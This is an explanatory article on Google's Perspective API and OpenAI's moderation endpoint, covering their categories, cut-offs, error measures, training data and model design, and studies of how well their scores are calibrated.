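# Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation Endpoint as Toxicity Classifiers: Thresholds, Calibration and Errors

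## What do the two services return, and how are such classifiers judged?

Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation endpoint are free online services that score text for harmful content. A program sends the service a comment, a forum post or a chatbot's reply, and the service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm it covers, such as insults, threats or hate. A higher score means higher model confidence that the text belongs in that category. To act on the scores, someone has to pick a cut-off (also called a threshold), the score at or above which a text counts as toxic or hateful. A website might then hide those texts, reject them or send them to a human moderator.

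### Who runs the services and who uses them

Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online threats, launched Perspective in 2017 with news publishers in mind. Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, described news sites that had closed their comment sections because finding abuse among millions of comments took too much money and labor.

Publishers and platforms use the score in quite different ways, several of which Jigsaw (2021) listed in a press release. The New York Times built a tool that uses Perspective to sort comments for its moderators and to approve those most likely to pass a manual review. Coral, Vox Media's commenting software, warns people before they post. In a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy, 40 percent of users changed their comment in response. The gaming platform FACEIT issues warnings and bans based on the toxicity score, and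 a human moderator hears appeals. A wrong score may delay a Times reader's comment or get a FACEIT player banned, so the Times and FACEIT have reason to want different cut-offs. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in February 2021. Jigsaw's later *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports almost two billion a day, from over 1,000 partners in 18 languages.

Researchers have also adopted Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, 18 of them critiques. Of the other 223 papers, 83 tested Perspective as a detector of abusive language, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots, and 29 used it to filter the text on which such models train. In a 2023 Tech Brew interview, *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI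 chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's head of engineering named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used Perspective on their models' output or training data.

OpenAI opened its moderation endpoint, an address to which programs send requests, in 2022. Its users include the writing assistant Grammarly and the audio company ElevenLabs, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The same post introduced the current model, omni-moderation, which OpenAI built on its language model GPT-4o and which accepts images as well as text. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists limits of 250 requests a minute on the free tier and 5,000 on the highest. Since June 2026, developers can also get scores for a prompt and its reply in the same call that generates the reply, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

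Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw offers no direct migration support. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Because nobody will be able to score text with Perspective after it closes, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

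OpenAI's endpoint still runs, on a model now more than two years old. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated 2 June, still lists the version of 26 September 2024 as the company's moderation model, and the changelog lists no successor from January to early August 2026. The newest copy of OpenAI's developer guide, whose code examples already call GPT-6.2 Astra, still directs users to "omni-moderation-latest", an alias for the current version. The only dated version behind that alias is omni-moderation-2024-09-26. The guide lists one other moderation model, an image classifier for child sexual abuse material that is open to approved organizations. The older text-moderation models went offline on 27 October 2025, so nobody can rerun the published tests of them.

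### Toxicity, hate and harassment

Perspective calls its categories attributes, and the main one is toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines this as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". The definition depends on how other people are likely to react and does not require a particular victim.

Perspective has six more attributes besides toxicity, which Votta (2019) briefly defines in *peRspective*, an R package for calling the service. Severe toxicity covers very hateful or aggressive comments and responds much less to mild cases, such as a friendly use of a swear word. Insult covers inflammatory or negative comments about a person or group, and profanity covers swearing and obscenity. Threat covers stated intentions to hurt somebody. Sexually explicit covers references to sexual acts or body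 parts. Identity attack, the attribute closest to hate speech, covers negative or hateful comments that target people because of their identity. Jigsaw also offered experimental attributes trained only on comments that New York Times moderators had tagged, including one that estimates whether the Times would reject a comment.

Hartmann and colleagues find these definitions too thin because each is a single sentence that doesn't explain how the attributes relate to toxicity or whether the set is complete. They also dispute the premise that toxicity drives people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there. The same comment may drive some readers away and keep others reading. This is a problem for the part of Jigsaw's definition about people leaving, but less so for the part about rudeness, since a comment can be rude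 whether or not anyone leaves.

OpenAI's categories depend on what a text contains and whom it targets. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide, lists thirteen.

| Category | What it covers | Input |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | Text |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | Text |
| hate | Hate based on a protected characteristic | Text |
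| hate/threatening | Such hate, with violence or serious harm towards the group | Text |
| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts, such as shoplifting | Text |
| illicit/violent | The same, with references to violence or getting a weapon | Text |
| self-harm | Promotion, encouragement or depiction of self-harm | Text, images |
| self-harm/intent | Speakers who are harming themselves or intend to | Text, images |
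| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement to self-harm, or advice on how to do it | Text, images |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or to promote sexual services | Text, images |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes anyone under 18 | Text |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Text, images |
| violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | Text, images |

OpenAI distinguishes hate from harassment using a closed list of eight grounds. Hate is content that expresses, incites or promotes hatred based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Hostility to any other group, such as chess players (OpenAI's example), is harassment. "Chess players are vermin" is therefore harassment, while the same sentence about a nationality is hate. Age, occupation and political affiliation are not on the list, so abuse of pensioners,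 journalists or party members is harassment. The two categories can overlap, because harassment may have any target, including a protected group.

Toxicity and hate overlap, but text can be one without being the other. A string of obscenities about a late train may be toxic but is not hate. A courteous argument that followers of some religion deserve fewer rights is hate under OpenAI's definition, though many readers would not call it rude. Hartmann and colleagues found studies of hate speech or political incivility that used the toxicity score as their measure without mentioning the difference. A claim that Perspective "misses hate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is based on the toxicity score or the identity attack score.

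### One response from each service

A request to Perspective contains the text and the attributes the user wants scored, and may name the language. According to Google's published interface specification, the response contains a summary score for the whole comment on each attribute. If the user requests them and the model supports it, the response also includes scores for parts of the comment, with each part's start and end positions. Each score has a type, by default "PROBABILITY", which the specification explains as a level of confidence in the label.

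In one of Votta's examples from July 2021, Perspective scored a comment ending "The commenter is just an idiot" at 0.932 for toxicity, 0.534 for severe toxicity and 0.960 for insult. The response has no field for whether the comment is toxic. Users can set a "scoreThreshold" in the request, but this only omits scores below that value from the response.

The user's own software assigns the yes-or-no label, or flag. A plugin that the Coral Project wrote for publishers rejects a comment by default if its toxicity score exceeds 0.8, and each site can change that threshold. On Votta's scores, the default would block the comment about the idiot but allow "What the hell is going on?", which scored 0.605.

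OpenAI returns flags as well as scores. Its guide gives the example of a still from a war film. The response starts with an overall flag, which is "true" in this case, and a flag for each of the thirteen categories, of which only violence is true. It then gives a score for each category, including 0.860 for violence, 0.377 for graphic violence, 0.001 for harassment and less than one in a million for hate. The last block shows whether each score applies to the text, the image or both.

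The guide does not give the cut-offs behind the flags. Its example shows only that the cut-off for violence is no higher than 0.860 and the cut-off for graphic violence is above 0.377. Developers who want a stricter or looser rule can ignore the flags and apply their own cut-off to the scores. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that a chatbot's refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful request.

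### Counting the errors

Once a cut-off is in place, a classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless text that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it misses. Suppose that human readers have judged 1,000 comments and found 50 of them harmful, which makes the base rate, the share of harmful texts in the material, 5 percent. An imaginary classifier then produces these counts:

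| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful comments that the classifier flags. If it flags 40 of 50, recall is 80 percent. The false negative rate is the share it misses, here 10 of 50 or 20 percent, so the two always add up to 100 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, here 95 of 950 or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are harmful, here 40 of 135 or about 30 percent. A moderator reviewing the flagged comments would find that about seven in ten are harmless, even though the classifier flags only one in ten harmless comments.

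Accuracy, the share of all comments that the classifier labels correctly, is a poor guide here. The classifier's accuracy is 89.5 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 95 percent.

Now take another 1,000 comments, of which 500 are harmful, and keep both error rates as they were. The classifier catches 400 of the harmful comments and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 harmless ones. Precision is 400 out of 450, or 89 percent. The classifier has not improved at all; there are simply more harmful comments to find and fewer harmless ones to trip over. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

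precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

At a base rate of 1 percent, the same classifier's precision falls to about 7 percent. Many research datasets contain far more abuse than an ordinary comment section because their makers searched for it, so precision measured on them is higher than it would be on ordinary comments. F1, a common summary measure equal to the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is inflated in the same way. It is 0.43 in the first batch and 0.84 in the second.

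All of these numbers are calculated as if the human judgments were correct. When readers disagree about whether a comment is hateful, some of the classifier's "errors" are disagreements with the reader who labeled it.

### Measures that need no cut-off

The most common measure for comparing classifiers without choosing a cut-off is ROC AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves from 1 down to 0. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

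Suppose a moderator considers two of the six comments in Votta's sample harmful, the one about the idiot (0.932) and another that tells a writer to go and do something obscene (0.959). The other four scored 0.605 ("What the hell is going on?"), 0.350, 0.073 and 0.065. Both harmful comments score higher than all four harmless ones, so ROC AUC is a perfect 1. But a site with a cut-off of 0.6 would flag "What the hell is going on?", and one with a cut-off of 0.95 would miss the comment about the idiot. A high ROC AUC means that good cut-offs may exist, but a site can still choose a bad one.

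ROC AUC also does not depend on the base rate. The imaginary classifier could have the same ROC AUC in both batches of 1,000 comments, although its flags were mostly wrong in the first and mostly right in the second. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does change with the base rate. A classifier that guesses at random has a precision equal to the base rate at any recall, so its AUPRC is about 0.05 in the first batch and 0.5 in the second. An AUPRC of 0.6 would be twelve times the chance level in the first batch but only 1.2 times in the second. OpenAI's developer document reports one AUPRC per category for omni-moderation but does not give the base rates alongside them, so the figures are hard to compare across categories.

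ROC AUC and AUPRC depend only on how a classifier ranks texts. If Perspective halved every score, both would stay the same, but every site with a cut-off of 0.7 would stop flagging anything. A separate test of calibration is needed to check whether a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70 percent chance of harm.

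## How were the two models trained to produce a score?

A score of 0.7 can mean different things depending on what the model was trained to predict. Jigsaw trained Perspective on the share of human raters who found a comment toxic, which kept the raters' disagreements in the data. OpenAI trained its moderation model on human decisions about whether a text breaks a written policy, and worked to remove disagreements between the people labeling the texts.

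### How Jigsaw turned ratings into labels

Perspective's training data consists of millions of comments from Wikipedia, The New York Times and other forums, according to *Google*, a copy of Jigsaw's documentation on the site of ModsysML, a third-party moderation tool. Only some of these comments are public because some contributors want theirs kept private, according to Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective. One of the public sets, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, has more than 100,000 comments.

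Three to ten paid raters read each comment and mark whether it has an attribute such as toxicity. The label is the share of raters who say it does, so a comment that six of ten raters call toxic gets a label of 0.6. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes an earlier version of the process, with at least ten raters per comment. Workers on the platform Crowdflower first took a test on comments with known answers. They then rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic" and answered yes or no for five narrower attributes, such as insult and threat. The Times moderators' tags, on 16 million comments, were used only for the experimental attributes, not for the toxicity score.

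The label is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, so it does not reflect how strongly they felt. A comment that ten raters all find mildly toxic gets a label of 1, while one that five find vile and five find harmless gets 0.5. Small panels also make the label noisy. A panel of three can only produce 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If 60 percent of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, the label from a panel of three will be 0 or 0.33 about 35 percent of the time. Training on millions of comments can average out much of this noise, but it cannot remove a bias that most raters share.

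Who the raters are therefore matters. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw never documented their demographics. The public Wikipedia set includes some demographic data on each worker, so the objection applies mainly to the private comments. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments*, Jigsaw has suggested that giving some raters more weight, based on expertise or background, could improve accuracy, but left this to future work.

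For languages with few forum comments, Jigsaw machine-translated labeled English comments into that language. A translated insult may sound milder or harsher than the original that the raters judged. The translated comments also lack insults that exist only in the other language.

### A mismatch between the definition and the instructions

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to drive someone away. Under the instructions for raters, either condition is enough. Rieder and Skop quote them as describing a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the labels do not match the definition Jigsaw gives its users.

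"This damn printer is a piece of crap" is rude but unlikely to drive anyone out of a thread about printers. "I have sent your posts to your employer" is polite but could well make its target leave. Both comments are toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition. A high Perspective score for the printer comment may therefore be a correct prediction of its raters' answers, even though the comment does not meet Jigsaw's own definition.

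It is unclear how much this mattered in practice. The instructions also contained eight examples, which may have guided raters more than the wording did. Measuring the effect would require ratings of the same comments under both wordings. The "or" seems deliberate, because Conversation AI's description of the first toxicity model also has it.

### A model that reads bytes

Perspective's early models worked with whole words. According to Rieder and Skop, the first research version used a "bag of words", which ignores word order. A later version turned each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning and fed the sequence to a neural network. Such a system has trouble with spellings outside its vocabulary.

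Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, replaced the vocabulary with bytes, the small units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Chinese character three. The model processes a comment as follows:

1. It turns each byte into a vector, a list of numbers.
2. At each position, it forms candidate blocks of one, two, three and four bytes.
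3. A small scoring network rates the candidates, and the model converts these ratings into weights that add up to 1.
4. The weighted sum of the candidates represents that position. In symbols, x̂ᵢ = Σ_b P_{b,i} X_{b,i}, where X_{b,i} is the block of size b at position i and P_{b,i} is its weight.
5. The model averages neighboring positions, which halves the length of the sequence, and passes the result to a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots.
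6. A final layer outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute.

Because the weights are learned, the model finds its own useful groups of letters instead of relying on a fixed list.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to fill in gaps, averaging 20 bytes, in unlabeled text. Half of this text came from a multilingual web collection and half from about 4.6 billion comments and messages, which Perspective had processed or partners had shared. (Perspective's clients could opt out of having their comments stored.) In the second stage, the model trained on 38 million labeled records, most of them in English. For a label y and an output p, the training penalty is

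−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p equals y. For a comment that six of ten raters tagged, the best possible output is therefore 0.6.

Reading bytes helps with odd spellings because a disguised word keeps most of its letters. A model with a fixed vocabulary might store "idiot" as one piece but break "id1ot" into "id", "1" and "ot", none of which is insulting. In bytes, the two spellings differ in one position out of five. Lees and colleagues tested this by replacing up to half the letters in English comments with look-alikes, such as "@" for "a". The models performed about equally on clean text. All of them did worse on disguised text, but the byte model was ahead at every level of disguise. The replacements were random, so the test does not measure how well the model handles the tricks people actually use.

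The new model also handles all its languages together, so no one has to identify a comment's language first. On comments that mix languages, its ROC AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the old Perspective, which had a separate model for each language. Most of that gain probably comes from multilingual training rather than from reading bytes, since a multilingual model of similar size that reads word pieces reached 0.87.

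Jigsaw began using the model in December 2021 for ten new languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English in Latin letters). English, French, German, Spanish and a few others stayed on older models, which Jigsaw planned to replace over time. English results from before the switch therefore come from a different kind of model.

### Only the first 501 characters

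Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Talas and Hutchings, report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. That is roughly 85 English words, enough for most comments but not for a long post or a chatbot's essay. A threat in the last line of a 2,000-character text could not affect its score. Jigsaw's published documentation does not mention the limit. It may come from the model itself, because Lees and colleagues capped their pre-training texts at 512 bytes, but that is a guess based on two similar numbers. If the limit were in bytes, it would cut off Chinese text after about 170 characters.

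### How OpenAI built its first moderation model

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that OpenAI started from a policy. The policy divides harmful content into five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and sets levels of severity within the first three. For hate, the top level is threats or calls for violence, and the next is derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements. The policy allows neutral mentions of a group and quoting someone's hateful words to comment on them. The model predicts eight categories: the five broad ones plus threatening hate, graphic violence and sexual content involving minors.

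Annotators then applied this policy to texts. OpenAI held regular sessions on borderline cases and on disagreements between the annotators and its own auditors, and rewrote the instructions to settle them. Jigsaw turns a six-to-four split among raters into a label of 0.6, whereas OpenAI would treat it as a reason to clarify the instructions. OpenAI's labels therefore have a more definite meaning, but they reflect the company's reading of its own policy, and the model cannot learn from them how many ordinary readers would object to a text.

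Because most texts are harmless, accuracy is a poor measure of how well annotators or classifiers perform. For each category, auditors therefore reviewed ten texts that annotators had labeled as violations and ten that the model scored above 50 percent. OpenAI also periodically split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors then checked a sample of the texts where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30 percent of the sample had wrong labels, annotators relabeled every text where the two disagreed.

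### Finding rare texts to label

Harmful texts were also hard to find. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, only 0.017 percent contained hateful threats, so a labeler reading at random would go through almost 6,000 prompts to find one. OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the texts that people label next. Each round began with a large random sample of production traffic, meaning texts from real use of OpenAI's services, with personal information masked. The current model scored them, and OpenAI picked texts in three ways:

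- some at random, to keep part of the data typical of real traffic
- some with scores above a cut-off, because they were likely violations
- some with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

OpenAI then pooled the selected texts. To make the mix more varied, it weighted each group of texts by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times larger than another got only ten times the weight.

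Markov and colleagues compared active learning with purely random selection. Both methods started with 6,000 labeled public texts and ran for three rounds, choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000 in each round. About 40 percent of the texts chosen by active learning broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4 percent of those chosen at random. For hate, the shares were 3.1 and 0.17 percent.

Active learning is better at improving detection of hate the model already partly recognizes than at finding kinds it misses entirely. If the current model scores a hateful text near zero, annotators will see that text only if it is picked at random, and hate is rarest among the random picks.

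Where even this produced too few examples, OpenAI generated more with GPT-3, an earlier language model. For its first self-harm examples, it gave GPT-3 templates that specified the narrator, the type of text and a random word to include, and that ruled out the phrase "self-harm". For other rare categories, it showed GPT-3 real examples and had people label the output. It also added sentences built from templates to weaken the model's association between group names and hate. Performance fell when the researchers added automatically labeled generated text that was twice the size of their labeled dataset.

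Public datasets were of limited use too, because they mostly contain short posts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's traffic contains long prompts. Adding 60,000 labeled production texts to about 159,000 public and synthetic ones raised AUPRC for hate on production traffic from 0.55 to 0.84.

OpenAI's model was a small GPT with its final layer replaced by eight separate outputs, one per category. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so a violent threat against a religious group can score high for both hate and violence. Only about 5 percent of the training texts were in languages other than English.

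### What OpenAI has disclosed about the current model

OpenAI has published much less about omni-moderation. When OpenAI released the model in 2024, it said the model had two new categories for illicit acts and did better than its predecessor in nearly all of the 40 languages tested. It also said the scores now better represent the probability of a violation, but did not explain how it had calibrated them.

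In a short account of the training data in its June 2026 developer document, OpenAI lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It describes the same loop as in 2022, with production data stripped of identifying details, active learning, expert annotation and synthetic text, and refers readers to the 2022 paper and the 2024 announcement for details. The 2022 paper is therefore still the fullest public account of the newer model, which handles images and thirteen categories, although the paper describes a small text-only model with eight categories.

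OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, how it turned GPT-4o into a classifier, how many texts it used or how many were in each language. It also has not said how many people label each text, who they are or how they settle disagreements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an odd score comes from the policy, the annotators or the choice of texts.

### One text, without its conversation

Both services score a text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. Perspective's raters also saw comments without the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw added toxicity labels to Civil Comments, a public set of comments from about 50 news sites. Its annotators could not see the comment that a reply was answering, according to TensorFlow's *Civil Comments* page.

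Jigsaw knew that context might help. Perspective's request format has a field for context, such as the article or the parent comment, but the models ignored it. Jigsaw promised in the documentation to use it in the future. Perspective's research page lists a 2020 study with the Athens University of Economics and Business in which raters did see the previous comment. Jigsaw gives privacy as its reason for scoring only individual comments. A service that took account of a writer's history would have to collect that history.

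Markov and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their policy counts "I will kill you" as violence, although the line may be harmless in a novel. The policy allows hateful quotations in a commentary, but the model can recognize the commentary only if it is in the same text as the quotation. The current model can consider an image and its caption together, but not when scoring hate or harassment. On its own, "See you at your house tonight" gets the same score from a friend as from a stranger who has been sending threats. A developer could include earlier messages in the request, but the score would then cover everyone's words, not just the latest reply.

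## Does a score of 0.7 mean a 70 percent chance?

A Perspective score of 0.7 usually doesn't mean a 70 percent chance, because on ordinary social media comments the chance is well below that. OpenAI says its current model's scores are probabilities, but the announcement gives no figures for checking this. Interpreting either score also requires knowing what it is supposed to be the probability of.

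### Three ways to read a score

A Perspective toxicity score of 0.7 could mean that 70 percent of readers would call the comment toxic. It could also mean that the comment has a 70 percent chance of belonging to the toxic class, as defined by, say, a majority vote of five raters. Or it could measure severity, so that the comment is worse than one scored 0.5 and milder than one scored 0.9.

The share of readers who would call a comment toxic is different from the probability that a majority of its raters will. If 70 percent of all readers would call a comment toxic, five readers picked at random will produce a toxic majority about 84 percent of the time. If 30 percent would, the figure is 16 percent. A score that equals the share of readers can therefore be wrong as a probability of the majority label. Neither number measures severity. Nearly everyone will recognize "you're a silly little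 man" as rude, while half of all readers may miss a veiled threat, which is worse.

Jigsaw mainly describes a Perspective score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. According to its documentation, in the copy kept by ModsysML, a score of 0.9 means "9 out of 10 people would consider this comment toxic". On an archived front page, Jigsaw describes the score as the likelihood that "someone" will perceive the text as toxic, which means the same thing if "someone" is a randomly chosen reader.

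But Jigsaw also describes the score as a degree of confidence. The same documentation for publishers describes the model as uncertain about comments scored between 0.3 and 0.7. In VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, Jigsaw engineer Lucy Vasserman says that the scores "already represent probabilities" and that mid-range scores indicate low confidence. If the score is the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, a mid-range score doesn't necessarily mean low confidence. A model can predict with high confidence that half of readers will find a comment toxic, and the right score is then 0.5.

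OpenAI describes its score as the probability that a text violates the policy for a category. Neither company offers its scores as a measure of severity, and both have separate categories for the worst material, such as severe toxicity and threatening hate. Researchers sometimes combine scores into their own index anyway. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) averaged five Perspective scores, including profanity and identity attack, to measure a tweet's toxicity. The average may work for comparing tweets, but it is no longer the chance that a reader will find a tweet toxic.

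### Measuring calibration

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) gives the usual definition of calibration: outcomes predicted with probability p should occur about a fraction p of the time, whatever p is. If S is the score and Y is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one, this means

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every s.

Take an imaginary classifier that only ever returns five different scores, and suppose that people have labeled 1,000 of the comments it scored.

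| Score | Comments | Toxic | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). All five points here lie below the diagonal, so the classifier overstates the chance of toxicity at each of them.

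Real classifiers return thousands of different scores, so researchers group them into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and plot one point per bin. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that plotting the point at the middle of the bin, instead of at the average score inside it, can make a perfectly calibrated classifier look miscalibrated by up to half a bin's width. Bins with few comments are also unreliable. With 60 comments at 0.7 in the example, chance alone could move the observed share by about 11 percentage points either way.

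Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, weighted by how many texts fall into each bin:

ECE = Σᵢ P(i) · |oᵢ − eᵢ|,

where P(i) is the fraction of texts in bin i, oᵢ the observed share of toxic texts and eᵢ the average score. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.38 + 0.06 × 0.45 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.177. The 600 comments at the bottom of the scale, which no moderator would ever look at, pull this average down. Among the 100 comments with scores of 0.7 or more, the average gap is 0.35.

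This classifier still ranks comments rather well, with a ROC AUC of 0.88, counting a tie as half a win. Replacing each score with the observed share of toxic comments in its row, so that 0.7 becomes 0.25 and 0.9 becomes 0.70, reduces ECE to zero but leaves ROC AUC at 0.88, because the order of the comments does not change. A program that gave every comment a score of 0.071, the overall share of toxic comments, would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would be no better than guessing at telling toxic comments from the rest.

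The same thing happens with real classifiers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained to spot unsafe prompts and replies. Qwen3Guard was among the best at ranking, with a high AUPRC, but its ECE was substantially higher than that of the best-calibrated model, LLaDA-Guard, which averaged 0.0875. Qwen3Guard was also wrong more often when it was more than 90 percent confident, and such mistakes are more harmful on a site that acts automatically on high scores.

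### Two independent tests of Perspective

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They scored all of them with Perspective and drew 1,000 for labeling, 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores. Five trained annotators labeled each tweet using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, without seeing the scores, and the majority label was used. Drawing equally from each band overrepresents high-scoring tweets but doesn't distort the calibration curve, because tweets were chosen at random within each band.

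Perspective ranked the tweets well, with a ROC AUC of 0.899, but a score of about 0.7 corresponded to only about a 20 percent chance that a tweet was abusive. The paper concludes that the scores only rank comments, so twice the score does not mean a comment is twice as likely to be abusive, or twice as abusive.

Jigsaw's claim is about the share of readers, but the use of a majority vote doesn't seem to explain the mismatch. Vidgen and colleagues also drew a separate curve for each of the five annotators, and all five curves were substantially below the diagonal. The average share of these annotators who called a tweet toxic was therefore also well below the score.

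The annotators are a more serious complication. The most lenient labeled 12 of the thousand tweets toxic and the strictest labeled 103, and their agreement was fairly low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). All were university-educated Europeans aged 18 to 30 with at least six weeks' practice in labeling hateful content. People with that practice may well not label a rude tweet toxic when Jigsaw's raters would have. Perspective's scores were much too high for these readers, but a different panel could have produced a smaller gap.

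A second test used a different kind of panel and also found that scores were too high. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, took 3,460 comments on news stories from August 2021, split almost equally between Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five American crowdworkers labeled each comment, again using Jigsaw's definition and a majority vote. Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores after a change in May 2022, so they drew curves for both versions. The later version's curves were closer to the diagonal, but all the curves lay entirely below it. Among comments scored 0.5, for example, fewer than half were toxic by majority vote.

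The three platforms had slightly different curves. At a score of 0.5, a YouTube comment was more likely to be toxic than a comment from Reddit or Twitter. A single table for converting scores to probabilities would therefore be a little wrong for at least two of them.

These gaps matter most to people counting toxic comments. If scores were probabilities, adding them up would give the expected number of toxic comments, so 50 tweets scored 0.2 would contain about 10 toxic ones. In the imaginary sample above, the scores add up to 248, but only 71 comments are toxic. Wu and Resnick found that adding up raw Perspective scores gave estimates that were far too high on all three platforms. After calibration, they estimated that 7.75 percent of comments on Reddit, 9.39 percent on Twitter and 12.93 percent on YouTube were toxic in 2022.

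### Why Perspective's scores run high

Part of the explanation is probably how Jigsaw adjusted the scores. Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2017 note by Jigsaw, report that the company normalized them on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Vidgen and colleagues say that Jigsaw did this with isotonic regression, a calibration method, and has not published the details. They understood the main aim to be letting a site keep its cut-off, such as 0.8, when Jigsaw updated the model.

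*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a test of how readily language models produce toxic text, argues that because Perspective is calibrated with isotonic regression, "we can meaningfully interpret the score as a probability of toxicity". Hartmann and colleagues call the same scores uncalibrated. Both views have some merit, because the scores may be well calibrated for a collection in which half the comments are toxic, but hardly any real comment section has that much toxicity.

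The normalization is also hard to reconcile with the claim about 9 out of 10 people. Jigsaw trained the model on the share of raters who called each comment toxic, but adjusting its output to a set of toxic and non-toxic comments turns the score into the chance that a comment comes from the toxic half of that set. That chance may not equal the share of readers who would object.

If the scores are calibrated for an even split, Bayes' theorem shows how to convert them for other material. It is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. For a comment with score s,

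odds of toxicity = [P(s | toxic) / P(s | harmless)] × [b / (1 − b)],

where b is the base rate. The first bracket states how much more common the score is among toxic comments than among harmless ones. In a half-toxic set, b is 0.5 and the second bracket equals 1. Calibration on that set means that the odds are s / (1 − s), so the first bracket must be s / (1 − s) too. Putting this back into the formula gives the odds for any other base rate:

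odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [b / (1 − b)].

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. At a base rate of 5 percent, a score of 0.7 gives odds of 2.33 × 0.0526 = 0.123, or a probability of about 11 percent. A score of 0.9 gives about 32 percent.

| Base rate | Score 0.5 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 17% | 32% |
| 10% | 10% | 21% | 31% | 50% |
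| 20% | 20% | 37% | 50% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

If 5 percent of comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.95 has an even chance of being toxic. The formula also predicts that the whole calibration curve will lie below the diagonal when fewer than half the comments are toxic, as it did in both tests. It would reproduce the 20 percent that Vidgen and colleagues found at 0.7 if about a tenth of all tweets to candidates were toxic. They don't report that share, so it is unclear whether the base rate explains the whole gap or stricter annotators account for some of it.

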